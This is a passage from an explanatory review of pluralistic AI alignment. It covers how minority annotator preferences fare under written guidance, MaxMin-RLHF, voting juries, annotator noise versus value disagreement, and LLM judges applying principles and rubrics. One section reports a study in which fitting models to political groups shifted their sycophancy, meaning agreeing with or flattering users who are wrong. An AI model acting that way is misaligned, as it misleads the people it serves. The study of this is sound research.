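A constitution learned from a group's own labels might avoid this problem because it describes the group's preferences, so the judge doesn't have to infer them. Nobody has yet compared the two approaches on the same data, and the judge could still interpret a vague principle in a stereotyped way.

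### Fewer labels for each text

Writing separate guidance for each group divides an already small dataset. In the 70-pair example, with one random annotator per pair, the 30% minority supplies 21 labels on average, and only 4.2 of them are on contested pairs. There is a 16% chance that the minority labels two or fewer contested pairs. A developer with only two such labels could hardly tell a shared preference from two mistakes.

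The 21 labels are also a weak test of the finished text. If a list fixed in advance agrees with 70% of them, the margin of error is about 20 percentage points, compared with 11 for all 70 labels. Getting 70 labels from the minority would take about 233 pairs at the same rate. Personal guidance is harder still, because if ten people label seven of the pairs each, about one in five will see no contested pair.

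Supporters of separate guidance can reply that most of the guidance can be shared. Everyone agrees on 56 of the 70 pairs, so the developer can learn the common principles from all the labels and write separate ones only for the disputed questions. The developer could also recruit more people from the minority, or ask everyone about the pairs that divide them. Either option requires knowing who holds the minority view, which records of age or nationality may not reveal.

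### Majorities within groups

People within a group disagree too. Suppose 20 of the 30 people who want a recommendation want a short one, and the other 10 want detailed reasons. If the developer follows the group's majority, those 10 lose out again, under guidance that is supposed to represent them. Splitting the group further would help them but leave even fewer labels for each guidance text.

In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained four small models to answer like 13 American groups, defined by party, gender, education, income or marital status. For each survey question, they treated the group's most common answer as preferred and every other answer as rejected, even if a large minority had chosen it. They counted independents with the party they leaned towards and left people who leaned towards neither out of the party groups. The researchers acknowledge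 that a model trained this way represents a group's most common views and not their range.

Groups also benefited unequally from the same amount of training. With direct preference optimisation (DPO), the models' agreement with Democrats' most common answers rose from 40% to 53% on average, while agreement with Republicans' rose from 35% to 42%. Across all 13 groups, average agreement was 40% without any adjustment, 41% when the prompt named the group and 47% with DPO.

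### Does matching a group lead to flattery?

Training a model on what a group likes to hear might make it sycophantic, so that it agrees with users even when they are wrong. Zhao and colleagues measured this with factual questions and posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They used only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, and removed most that revealed the writer's background. The models trained with DPO therefore got no instruction during the test about which group to represent.

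The effect on sycophancy depended on how it was measured. After DPO training on Democrats' answers, three of the four models became more emotionally supportive of authors describing a conflict, and after training on Republicans' answers, all four became less so. But the models trained on Democrats' answers were less likely to accept the author's account of the conflict. They also abandoned correct answers to factual questions less often when a user expressed doubt, doing so on 10% of questions, compared with 13% for the models trained on Republicans' answers.

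The study shows that fitting a model to a group can change its behaviour in ways that a test of agreement with the group would miss. A single sycophancy score can also hide these changes, because increases on some measures cancel out decreases on others. Across all the models and methods, the individual measures moved about twice as far, on average, as the combined score. The study doesn't show that fitting a model to a group generally makes it sycophantic.

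Some of the changes may reflect opinions rather than flattery. One father had refused to let his 14-year-old daughter join an astronomy club. A model trained on Republicans' answers largely defended his decision, while the version trained on Democrats' answers questioned it but called him a concerned and involved parent. The researchers trained each model only once, and all four had fewer than 10 billion parameters. They didn't test judges, so a judge with a group's written guidance might behave differently.

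### Choosing guidance for shared answers

When an assistant serves one person, that person can choose the guidance. But a developer who trains one model for everyone needs a single reward for each answer, and a moderator has to keep or remove a comment for the whole community.

Freedman proposes a jury of personal reward models. A language model writes several candidate answers, each juror's reward model ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. In a demonstration, simulated jurors held moral views meant to represent the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. Both the make-up of the jury and the voting rule could substantially change the result.

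The earlier example with four answers about car-free streets shows why. Suppose seven of ten jurors rank the answer with several positions first and three rank the recommendation with reasons first. Three of the voting rules Freedman considers pick the answer with several positions, but the fourth, the Borda count, again picks the reasoned recommendation. If six of the ten jurors came from the minority, all four rules would pick the reasoned recommendation. The jury makes these choices visible, but someone still has to appoint the jurors and pick the rule.

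MaxMin-RLHF, a method from 2024, instead trains one model for whichever group it serves worst. It finds the groups by clustering, with the same two alternating steps that Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues later adapted for their travellers, and learns a reward model for each. Leaving aside the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, the goal is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{g}\ U_g(\pi)$$

Here $U_g(\pi)$ is the average score that group $g$'s reward model gives to the answers of model $\pi$.

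Suppose each group gives 1 to its preferred answer about the streets and 0 to the other. A model does best for the worse-off group by giving each answer half the time, so both groups average 0.5. Always setting out several positions would give the majority 1 and the minority 0, averaging 0.7 per person. The method therefore gives up 0.2 of average satisfaction to protect the minority, and like a maximin voting rule, it does so however small the minority is. If both groups scored a compromise answer at 0.6, the minority would do better with it than under either policy, and the method would choose it every time.

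The method also has to compare scores between groups, which preference labels don't allow. If 1 were added to all of the minority's scores, they would fit its labels equally well, but the majority would count as the worse-off group and the model would always set out several positions. So before training, the developer has to decide when people who want different things count as equally satisfied.

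## Whether annotators' disagreement is noise or a difference in values

Proportional lists, separate texts and MaxMin-RLHF all assume that the 30% who chose the recommendation really wanted one. If they were careless or had no preference, there is no minority to protect, and a program that drops their labels improves the judge. In the example with 70 pairs, a judge that always follows the majority would then be right on all 14 contested pairs, while one that sided with the supposed minority 30% of the time would get about four wrong. But if the 30% meant what they chose, the judge that always follows the majority overrules them every time.

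### Ratings with no stable preference behind them

Survey researchers met this problem long before AI developers did. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people who answered the same political question months apart gave almost random answers. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. People without an opinion give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many of the ratings used to train AI models have the same flaw.

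They sort ratings into four classes. A non-attitude is a rating with no preference behind it. A constructed preference is one someone forms on the spot from whatever comes to mind, so it may differ next time. A measurement artifact comes from the rating process, for example when someone doesn't read the answer. The remaining ratings express genuine preferences, though some are still unsettled.

The researchers searched PRISM for cases where one person had scored the same model's identical answer to the same prompt more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They found 44 and classified them by hand to see how often each class occurs.

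| Content | Cases | Non-attitude | Constructed preference | Measurement artifact | Genuine but unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greetings and thanks | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Facts | 8 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Opinion or taste | 10 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Contested values | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Requests for a piece of work | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 44 | 25 (57%) | 14 (32%) | 4 (9%) | 1 (2%) |

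One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times and gave it 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

The 57% is a share of contradictory ratings only, and Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that they can't estimate how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general. All 25 non-attitudes concerned greetings or facts. This is partly a result of the method, because the coders asked whether the content gave anyone a plausible reason to have a preference. For a question like street policy, constructed preferences matter most, and the researchers say these carry some information. They consider it defensible to train on an answer that someone picks in 75% of contexts as a weak preference.

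Their evidence on wording is cleaner. PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful prompts are, contains three pairs of prompts that make the same request in different words. When the same person rated both prompts in a pair, the two scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of 281 comparisons and by no more than 15 points in 70.8%. One annotator gave 100 to one version of a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to the other.

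The researchers also tested the effect of filtering out inconsistent annotators. They measured consistency by comparing how much a person's harm ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy, with how much they varied within random sets of prompts that the person had rated. The less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on average. Removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

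Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that unstable ratings make the results more permissive. But an annotator who carefully separates dangerous privacy questions from harmless ones would also give varied ratings within that theme. The filter could therefore remove a considered minority view that is more permissive than average. The researchers leave open whether such filtering improves a reward model.

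Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, suggest looking at the task before the labels. If the task is to count the words in a document, disagreement means someone made a mistake. If it is to identify what a picture shows, clear instructions help, but some pictures remain ambiguous. If it is to identify sexist or political language, annotators have to draw on their own beliefs, and Kraus and Kroll would preserve the annotators' disagreement as a signal.

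Kraus and Kroll warn against forcing agreement on tasks that depend on beliefs. Researchers at UCLA once defined television violence so precisely that their annotators agreed closely, but the definitions put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime show *Walker, Texas Ranger*. To reduce noise, Kraus and Kroll recommend pilot studies, training, short tasks and attention checks.

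Substantial disagreement can remain after those steps. In their own study, 80 people who had practised the task and passed an attention check judged whether 50 questions from PRISM called for a subjective or value-based answer. Agreement was only 0.21, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Different interpretations of "subjective" might explain most of the disagreement, but inattention probably doesn't. The classification also applies to whole tasks, so it can't show whether a particular label on a question of values was a mistake.

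### Signs that people disagree deliberately

Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026), in *The Consensus Trap*, reviewed 346 papers on data annotation and concluded that the field more often makes the opposite error, treating real differences between people as faulty measurement. They add that agreement can be artificial, because data workers with insecure jobs may give the answer they think the client wants when an honest but unusual one could cost them money. A developer who sees little disagreement therefore can't assume that the annotators share values.

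Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, looked for deliberate disagreement in HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 posts. Three annotators labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and they disagreed on 48.7% of the posts in the training set. In 405 of the 950 disputed posts in the test set (42.6%), annotators were split only between hate speech and offensive. They may draw the line between the two in different places, but careless annotators would also be most likely to confuse neighbouring categories.

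The words that annotators highlighted to justify their labels are better evidence. Pairs who chose different labels overlapped in their highlights about as much as pairs who chose the same one, with averages of 0.59 and 0.57, where 1 means identical highlights. If careless reading had caused the disputes, people who chose different labels should have highlighted different words. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words and still disagreed. Most of them had evidently read the post, though they may have understood "hate speech" differently.

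Muhumuza and colleagues then trained the language model BERT in three ways: on majority labels, on soft labels, and with a separate output for each of 106 annotators, as Davani and colleagues had done. They averaged the separate outputs to get a final verdict.

| Result on the test set | Majority labels | Soft labels | Separate outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on agreed posts | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
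| Accuracy on disputed posts | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Average confidence when wrong about hate speech versus offensive | 0.710 | 0.648 | 0.495 |

The model trained on majority labels was fairly confident even when it was wrong about disputed posts. The other methods reduced this confidence but didn't raise accuracy on those posts. That isn't strong evidence against them, because accuracy requires one correct label per post, and people disagree about what that label should be on a disputed post. The researchers also point out that averaging the separate outputs merges the annotators' views again.

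With only three annotators per post, they can't rule out noise, since one person's misreading is enough to produce a two-to-one split. A simple calculation shows how serious this limit is. Suppose everyone agreed about every post but chose a wrong label one time in five, picking each of the two wrong labels equally often. All three annotators would then agree on

$$0.8^3 + 2(0.1)^3 = 0.514$$

or 51.4% of posts, and disagree on 48.6%, almost exactly the rate in HateXplain. Real disagreement was less even, ranging from 35.5% of normal posts to 67.9% of offensive ones, but people may simply make more mistakes on harder posts.

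### Answers that lose without being rejected

In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people in Malaysia to judge AI answers to 107 prompts on matters such as religion, labour and language. Each prompt had three answers, and three people said whether each answer was acceptable and why.

On 85 prompts (79%), at least two answers were each acceptable to two or more of the three people. A developer who keeps only the most popular answer would discard others that most of the three found acceptable, so the study doesn't show minority views losing a vote. For a prompt about using Malay in a private company, all three people accepted an answer with practical advice. Two also accepted one about the tension between national identity and business norms, which the developer would discard.

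The 79% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Participants accepted 65% of the answers they saw. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more answers with majority support. Similarly, 21.5% of prompts had more than one answer that all three people accepted, compared with about 18% expected by chance. Chua and colleagues checked for indiscriminate acceptance and found that people who accepted more answers were no less likely to side with the majority, but a sample of 20 people is too small to rule out a moderate relationship.

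The written reasons are therefore the main evidence that people deliberately accepted several answers. If they did, several people in the seven-to-three vote on the car-free streets pair might accept either answer, and a judge could side with the three without much objection from the other seven.

### Rules that a majority vote erases

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren et al., 2026) tries to infer the rules annotators follow from their labels, without asking them. A model first tags each conversation with factual concepts, such as "the user asks for advice" or "the model changes the subject". For each annotator, a program then finds combinations of concepts that predict an "unsafe" label. The result resembles a personal constitution made up of these combinations. As a check, the researchers told one AI annotator to treat weapons as safe and another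 to treat drugs as safe, and the method recovered the difference from their labels.

They applied it to DICES, a dataset in which 123 people each rated the same 350 conversations, and found several causes of disagreement. Some annotators had mistakenly marked a conversation as unsafe because of what the user wrote, although the task was to judge the model's reply. Others objected when the model changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user. The instructions didn't clearly cover this, so the researchers blame the policy's wording. They acknowledge that clarifying a policy often means choosing between values, so unclear wording can be hard to distinguish from a real difference in values.

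Judgments also differed between groups of annotators. In one conversation, a user claimed that the Earth is flat, and the model replied kindly about the wonders of nature before asking about Mount Everest. Millennial annotators tended to consider the reply unsafe, while older ones were more likely to accept it.

The researchers then compared each group's rules with rules learned from the overall majority vote. Most groups had rules that identified conversations the group considered unsafe but the majority had labelled safe. A model trained on the majority labels wouldn't learn these objections. The method explained more of the disagreement for smaller groups than for the largest group in each category, such as women or White annotators. The largest groups' rules were close to the majority's.

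This is more direct evidence of lost values than a count of split votes, because it identifies what people objected to. But some rules may reflect chance patterns, since the sample has only 350 conversations. The method also assumes that a conversation is safe unless a rule makes it unsafe, so it can't capture a minority's reason for being more permissive. The researchers suggest adding the smaller groups' rules to the shared policy, which would let every group add prohibitions but not permissions.

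### When one person wants several things

A single annotator can also have conflicting priorities. Someone might want readers to make up their own minds about car-free streets but also to get useful advice. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, call this internal pluralism, where one person judges a system by several priorities and none clearly overrides the others. A forced choice records which option the annotator picked but not the conflict behind it.

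Flanigan and Si looked for signs of such conflict in interviews with 20 people who had each compared three pairs of possible kidney recipients. Eighteen showed at least one sign of indecision, and eight did so on two or more of their comparisons. One said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." The count included hedging and self-correction, which are common in speech, so it probably overstates real conflict. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) provides some support. Annotators who went back and forth between the two answers at least twice while reading a preference pair disagreed with others more often.

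Flanigan and Si used simulations to estimate how much damage forced choices do. Each simulated person had five priorities. When torn or indifferent, the person flipped a coin, followed their most important priority or chose the option most like themselves. The program's estimates of how much each priority mattered were off by 14% to 24% of the largest possible error. The resulting decisions lost only 0.5% to 2.6% of the available benefit on average, but 17% to 39% in the worst case. Forced choices may therefore matter little for typical decisions but a lot for a few difficult ones.

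Letting the simulated people say that they couldn't decide made learning much faster. In one setting, the program had nearly the right priorities after about 25 questions, while a program that used forced choices was still more than three times as far off after 100. But the simulated people reported their indecision honestly, whereas real annotators might use the option to avoid thinking.

Some priorities don't show up in single comparisons. Suppose someone has to divide two items between a relative and a stranger, and strongly wants each to get one but also slightly favours the relative. Asked about only one item, this person can't tell which choice would be equal, because that depends on who gets the other item. Equality gives no reason to prefer either choice, so only the slight favouritism affects the answer. A program that learns from such answers would give both items to the relative.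 Flanigan and Si prove that no method can recover this kind of priority from any number of single-case comparisons.

An annotator for an AI judge could have a similar wish, such as wanting an assistant's recommendations not to favour drivers every time. That wish may give them no reason to prefer either answer in a single pair, so their choices could look random even though they care about the overall pattern.

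### Tests that separate the cases

| Test | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the same person again later | Whether the choice is stable | A stable misunderstanding, or a wish about the overall pattern |
| Reword the prompt or swap the answers | Whether wording or order affected the choice | A stable misunderstanding |
| Allow "either" or "can't decide" | Indifference and inner conflict | People who use the option to save effort |
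| Ask for a written reason | Which standard the person applied | Reasons that the person made up afterwards |
| Compare one person's choices on related pairs | Whether a consistent view lies behind them | A consistent misreading of the task |
| Use a larger panel | How large the split is | What caused it |

Consistency alone doesn't prove a difference in values. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may understand "helpful" as informative and another as emotionally supportive. Each could answer consistently, but the developer should clarify the instructions before writing separate guidance for them. The DICES annotators who judged the user's message could also pass a consistency test.

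Written reasons can reveal such misunderstandings, but Oesterling and colleagues warn that people often can't report accurately how they made a decision, and that collecting explanations is expensive. A developer could ask for reasons only on disputed pairs and check whether they predict the annotator's other choices.

*The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) found that differences between annotators recurred across items, a pattern that cannot be seen when a dataset omits annotators' identities. One annotator had labelled the main emotion in only 184 of 1,677 items, and these missing labels accounted for much of the apparent disagreement.

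Adding annotators can only partly explain why they disagree. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites earlier research in which disagreement about what sentences mean persisted as more people rated them, which makes it unlikely that a few unusual raters caused the split. But Saravanan and colleagues proved that no number of anonymous forced choices can show whether people have stable differences or all choose inconsistently.

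### What a few labels allow

Saravanan and colleagues also calculate that, with the thresholds from their simulations, being 95% sure of correctly diagnosing the stable 70% to 30% split would take about 6,800 repeated questions, 27,000 anonymous labels and 430 labels with an option to abstain. These are worst-case figures, and clear-cut cases need far fewer.

Suppose the developer asks 14 annotators about the car-free streets pair and asks them again a few weeks later. If the 70% to 30% split reflects stable views, nobody will change their answer. If each annotator instead chooses at random with 70% to 30% odds, about six of the 14 will change, and the chance that nobody does is only 0.05%. Even if people with stable views slipped 5% of the time, only one or two would change their answers. Fourteen repeated answers are therefore enough to tell a stable split from pure noise, but too few to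 measure a mixture of the two precisely.

How the developer distributes the labels matters as much as how many there are. If 70 pairs each get one anonymous label, the developer can't run any test that compares a person's own choices. The developer could instead collect 70 labels by having ten identified people label the same seven pairs. Suppose five of those pairs offer a choice between an answer that presents several positions and one that makes a recommendation. People with stable views would choose the same kind of answer all five times. If everyone chose at random, with a 70% chance of picking one kind and a 30% chance of picking the other, only about two of the ten would do so.

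However, seven pairs cover far fewer subjects than 70, so the program would have less material for its principles. A developer could instead first collect one label for each of 70 pairs and look for candidate principles that oppose each other, including any the program later drops. Ten people could then label five new pairs on one disputed subject, with an option to say "either" and space to give their reasons. This would add 50 labels for each subject the developer checks.

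## Whether the guidance or the judging model decides

Suppose the extra labels confirm that 30% of annotators want recommendations, and the developer puts "give a clear recommendation" in the guidance alongside "set out several positions". The judge can still decide every pair against the minority's principle, depending on how it applies the list. In their June 2026 study of constitutional preference reconstruction, Clifford and colleagues measured how much of a verdict comes from the written principles and how much from the judge applying them.

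### From principles to verdicts

The study divides the process into three jobs. A language model called the discoverer reads labelled pairs and proposes principles, as in Inverse Constitutional AI. An annotator model applies each principle to each pair separately and votes for the first answer, the second or neither. The executor then produces one verdict per pair.

The researchers ran six language models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek v3.1, on each of three datasets, AlpacaEval, Chatbot Arena and PRISM. Each of the 18 combinations produced a list of 30 principles. Five executors then applied each list to new pairs, 128 from AlpacaEval and 400 from each of the other datasets.

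One executor was a language-model judge that read the whole list of principles and picked an answer. The other four followed explicit rules based on the annotator model's votes. Majority vote counts the principles on each side. Priority vote follows whichever applicable principle agreed most often with the training labels. A decision tree works through a series of questions about the votes, and LightGBM is a standard program that combines many small trees. The refined principles in the table come from ICAI+, the researchers' filtering and rewriting procedure.

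| Executor | Labels matched, original principles | Labels matched, refined principles | Agreement with the judge, original | Agreement with the judge, refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model judge | 64.5% | 65.5% | – | – |
| Majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% | 73.4% | 78.4% |
| Priority vote | 60.1% | 62.5% | 71.0% | 75.2% |
| LightGBM | 61.3% | 64.6% | 72.8% | 76.5% |
| Decision tree | 58.0% | 62.3% | 67.3% | 74.8% |

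With the same original principles, the judge and the majority vote gave different verdicts on 26.6% of pairs. Exactly one of them matched the human label on each of those pairs, and the judge did so slightly more often. Its overall accuracy was 3.8 points higher, so the 26.6% must split into 15.2% where the judge was right and 11.4% where the majority vote was right.

Clifford and colleagues think the judge gained its advantage by doing things a vote count can't, such as ignoring a vague principle or adding an unwritten standard. If so, some of the accuracy credited to the list would come from the judge. A simpler explanation for part of the gap is that few of the original principles applied to each test pair. The study's coverage figures show that only about five of the 30 applied to an average pair, so one or two votes could change the result. About 15 of the refined principles applied.

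The models also disagreed about what individual principles meant. Each of the six models applied the same 60 original principles, ten from each model. When two models agreed that a principle applied, they favoured the same answer 72.2% of the time, or 73.0% with refined principles. A single model run twice agreed with itself 80.5% of the time. Inconsistency within a single model therefore accounts for most of the disagreement between models, and switching models adds about eight percentage points. GPT-4o and DeepSeek v3.1 agreed 80% of the time, while GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.4-nano agreed only 65% of the time.

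Many principles contain words that people understand differently. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a rubric that OpenAI proposed for detecting political bias in ChatGPT. The rubric uses terms such as "objectivity" and "legitimate viewpoints", which people from different political traditions interpret differently, so the judge has to choose one interpretation. The sample principle about setting out "more than one reasonable position" has the same problem. A judge that treats keeping cars on every street as unreasonable will count fewer reasonable positions than one that doesn't.

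### One pair with two opposed principles

Suppose a judge compares the two answers about car-free streets using guidance that contains the principles "set out several positions", "give a clear recommendation" and "admit uncertainty". The first favours the answer with several positions, and the second favours the one with a clear recommendation.

Annotator models could differ on the third. One might treat listing several positions as a way of admitting uncertainty, while another might treat the principle as inapplicable. The study's instructions required annotator models to be decisive and to abstain only if a rule truly couldn't apply, which makes a vote more likely.

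| Executor | If "admit uncertainty" doesn't apply | If it favours several positions |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | A tie, so the answer shown first wins | Several positions |
| Priority vote | Several positions | Several positions |
| Language-model judge | Whichever answer it prefers | Whichever answer it prefers |

Under majority vote, the principles tie one to one unless the third applies. The study broke ties in favour of the answer labelled A, so the outcome would depend on the order of the answers. Under priority vote, the minority always loses, because the principle "set out several positions" matched more of the training labels.

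In the study, the language-model judge had to choose the better answer overall in light of the principles and reply with a single letter. The prompt didn't explain how to resolve conflicts between principles. If the first two principles have weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ and nothing else applies, the answer with several positions wins when $w_1 > w_2$. The list gives neither weight, so the judge's own preference decides which answer wins, and neither the guidance nor the verdict shows this.

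*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) tested how judges handle such conflicts, using six open models without step-by-step reasoning. The models correctly handled every control case, in which one answer was better overall or the two were equal. But when the criteria conflicted and the rubric didn't rank them, the models picked a winner that the rubric didn't support in 9% to 81% of 1,345 cases, depending on the model. Some in effect invented a majority rule. The 9% figure suggests that a judge can often recognise an undecided case if it has the option to say so. Better reasoning helps a judge follow a rule, but it can't supply a trade-off that the rubric leaves out.

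*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes limiting this discretion with methods borrowed from American law. Rules of interpretation would constrain the judge, and a separate procedure would revise unclear principles, much as government agencies clarify vague statutes. These methods could settle what "reasonable" means, but they wouldn't settle the street pair unless somebody also decided when recommendations take priority. The developer would then have to defend that decision to the group that lost.

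### What written criteria leave out

A judge also has to rely on its own preferences when the guidance omits something important. Two benchmarks compare written criteria with other sources of judgment, and their results seem at first to conflict.

For *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 1,147 difficult preference pairs. In many of them, the worse answer was longer or looked more polished. Experts wrote a rubric for each prompt, a short list of yes-or-no criteria, without seeing the answers. Two people and a Gemini model then judged 100 of the pairs, using either the experts' rubrics or rubrics that Gemini had written.

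| Who compared the answers | With human-written rubrics | With Gemini's rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92% correct | 61% correct |
| Gemini | 83% correct | 54% correct |

Accuracy fell by about 30 points when Gemini's rubrics replaced the human-written ones, whether people or Gemini applied them. Using Gemini instead of people to apply the rubrics lowered accuracy by only seven to nine points, and part of that drop could be chance because the sample is small. On these pairs, the rubric mattered much more than who applied it. In the full benchmark, seven judge models also did 22 to 28 points better with human-written rubrics than with their own.

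The generated rubrics often missed the point of the prompt. One user asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year" without giving an interest rate. The human-written rubric required the answer to ask for the missing information. The generated one rewarded correct arithmetic, so it favoured an answer that made up a rate of 3%. Five methods for generating rubrics, including the Auto-Rubric method of Xie and colleagues, recovered between 26% and 54% of the experts' criteria. Most of their criteria matched none of the experts'.

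This is a reason for caution about automatically written guidance in general, but the RubricBench methods generated criteria from the prompt, whereas distillation also has preference labels to learn from. The benchmark also provides little evidence about minority views, because a senior reviewer kept only criteria that the experts agreed on, removed subjective ones, and checked each rubric for contradictory principles. The 92% therefore measures how well people can apply agreed standards.

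Even with the experts' rubrics, judges sometimes applied their own standards. In one case, both answers about drinking water met every criterion, and the judge broke the tie by choosing the one it thought fitted better with "healthy hydration practices", which the rubric didn't mention. In another, the rubric required a real professional quarterback and a screenplay format. Neither answer named a real professional quarterback, so the judge counted the criteria each answer met and chose the one that met four out of five. The researchers give these as examples and don't report how often each kind of mistake occurs.

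*JudgmentBench* (2026) found that even criteria written by experts can miss most of what matters. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write answers to 30 legal tasks, such as drafting advice about a merger, at three levels of quality. Fifty-one legal professionals scored the answers to some tasks against detailed rubrics written by legal experts, and compared answers in pairs for the others.

The researchers then checked how well each method recovered the intended order, using a rank correlation that is 1 for a perfect match and averages 0 for random orders. Comparisons scored 0.908 and rubrics 0.150. Comparing two answers also took less time than scoring one with a rubric, with medians of 1.9 and 4.7 minutes. GPT-5.4 also recovered the order better when it made comparisons.

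The researchers think lawyers may recognise persuasive or shrewd work without being able to list in advance what makes it so. If that is right, preference labels contain information that written criteria lose, even when nobody disagrees about which answer is better. But the design favours comparisons, because Claude was instructed to raise or lower six qualities together, including depth, precision and nuance, so the better answers may have had a recognisable style. Real drafts are often strong in one respect and weak in another, and a rubric might help more there. The intended order was also less obvious than one would expect from the 0.908, since in a separate check GPT-5.4 preferred the "excellent" answer to the "good" one only 69 times out of 100.

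The two benchmarks probably differ because they test different kinds of quality. An answer either includes a request for the missing interest rate or doesn't, and one line of guidance can describe that. Good legal judgment comes in degrees and is harder to put into words. People who prefer recommendations about street policy may also care about which recommendation is sensible or how firmly an answer makes it, even though the basic preference looks easy to write down. If the guidance includes only "give a clear recommendation", it leaves those other criteria to the judging model.

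### Whether more judges would help

If the verdict depends on the judge, using several judges might balance out their preferences. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested this with nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3. In the main test, the models read two sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. One hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli counted a model as wrong if it differed from their most common answer.

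Nine judges provide nine independent opinions only if their mistakes are unrelated. Kohli estimates the effective number of votes as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar{\phi}}$$

Here $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar{\phi}$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With $\bar{\phi} = 0.391$, the nine judges were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. Panels of ten people, simulated from the human labels, were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes on this and two similar datasets.

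The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. If the judges had made independent errors, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time. Established methods of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the actual and expected accuracy. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike. On RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two answers, the nine models' votes were equivalent to 1.99 independent votes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that cheaper models built for rubric grading also tend to make the same errors as language-model judges, so adding one to a panel may not add much independence.

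The results most relevant to minority views concern sentences on which people were divided. Kohli measured the share of the panel's votes that would have to change to match the human split. It was 19% for the third of sentences with the most human agreement and 35% for the third with the least. Some mismatch is expected because nine votes can't match a divided population exactly. If people split 50%, 40% and 10%, nine of them chosen at random would miss the split by 17% on average. So chance accounts for perhaps half of the 35%, and the rest suggests that the models tend to converge on one answer where people don't.

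Nine models that share a bias toward balanced answers could therefore all vote for several positions on the street pair. Their agreement might only be one preference counted nine times, which would make it weaker support for overruling the minority than it appears. When all nine models agreed in Kohli's main test, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Independent judges of the same quality would have been unanimously wrong on only about 0.02% of such items.

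Disagreement between judges also affects training. In *Judging the Judges* (October 2026), Liu, Harrington and colleagues trained the same small model on the same medical rubrics with five different judges. The untrained model scored 0.257 on HealthBench. After training, its score ranged from 0.296 with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the judge to 0.339 with GPT-4o-mini, so training raised the score by about 0.04 to 0.08, depending on the judge.

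Averaging two judges' ratings didn't solve the problem. Training on the average of Gemini's and DeepSeek's ratings gave 0.307, well below the 0.338 from DeepSeek alone. Liu and colleagues got 0.347 by ignoring the roughly 5% of answers on which the two judges strongly disagreed. They replaced each disputed answer's score with the average for the other answers to the same prompt, so that training neither encouraged nor discouraged it. Their best result, 0.364, used DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini and also gave more weight to more confident ratings.

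The gain from filtering depended heavily on how much disagreement between ratings the researchers allowed. On a smaller test set, the model scored 0.314 without filtering and 0.330 when they dropped answers whose ratings differed by more than 30% of the scale. With limits of 25% and 35%, it scored 0.301 and 0.273, both worse than without filtering. On a science test, the best combination didn't beat the best single judge by a statistically significant margin. The main medical result is more convincing because the combined method still ranked first when a judge from another model family graded the answers.

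Dropping disputed answers resembles NVIDIA's practice of removing divisive pairs from its datasets. Liu and colleagues warn that it could exclude cases where one judge correctly flags a safety problem that the other misses. It could also discard the verdict of the only judge that agrees with a minority. If one judge favours the recommendation about car-free streets and the other strongly disagrees, training ignores the answer and the model keeps its previous behaviour. If both judges prefer several positions, the filter has no effect.

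### Replacing the judge with an explicit rule

Defenders of written guidance can reply that the developer doesn't have to let a language model decide. With refined principles in Clifford and colleagues' study, a simple majority vote matched 64.6% of human labels and the language-model judge matched 65.5%, a difference well within the margin of error. When the two disagreed, each matched the human label about half the time, so the judge's hidden weighing of the principles no longer gave it a clear advantage.

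An explicit rule also leaves a record that shows the developer each principle's vote on a pair, which side lost and how often a given principle has changed a verdict. Clifford and colleagues suggest using disagreement between executors to find examples that people should examine before training. When the judge and the majority vote differ on a pair, the guidance may lack an exception or leave a priority undecided.

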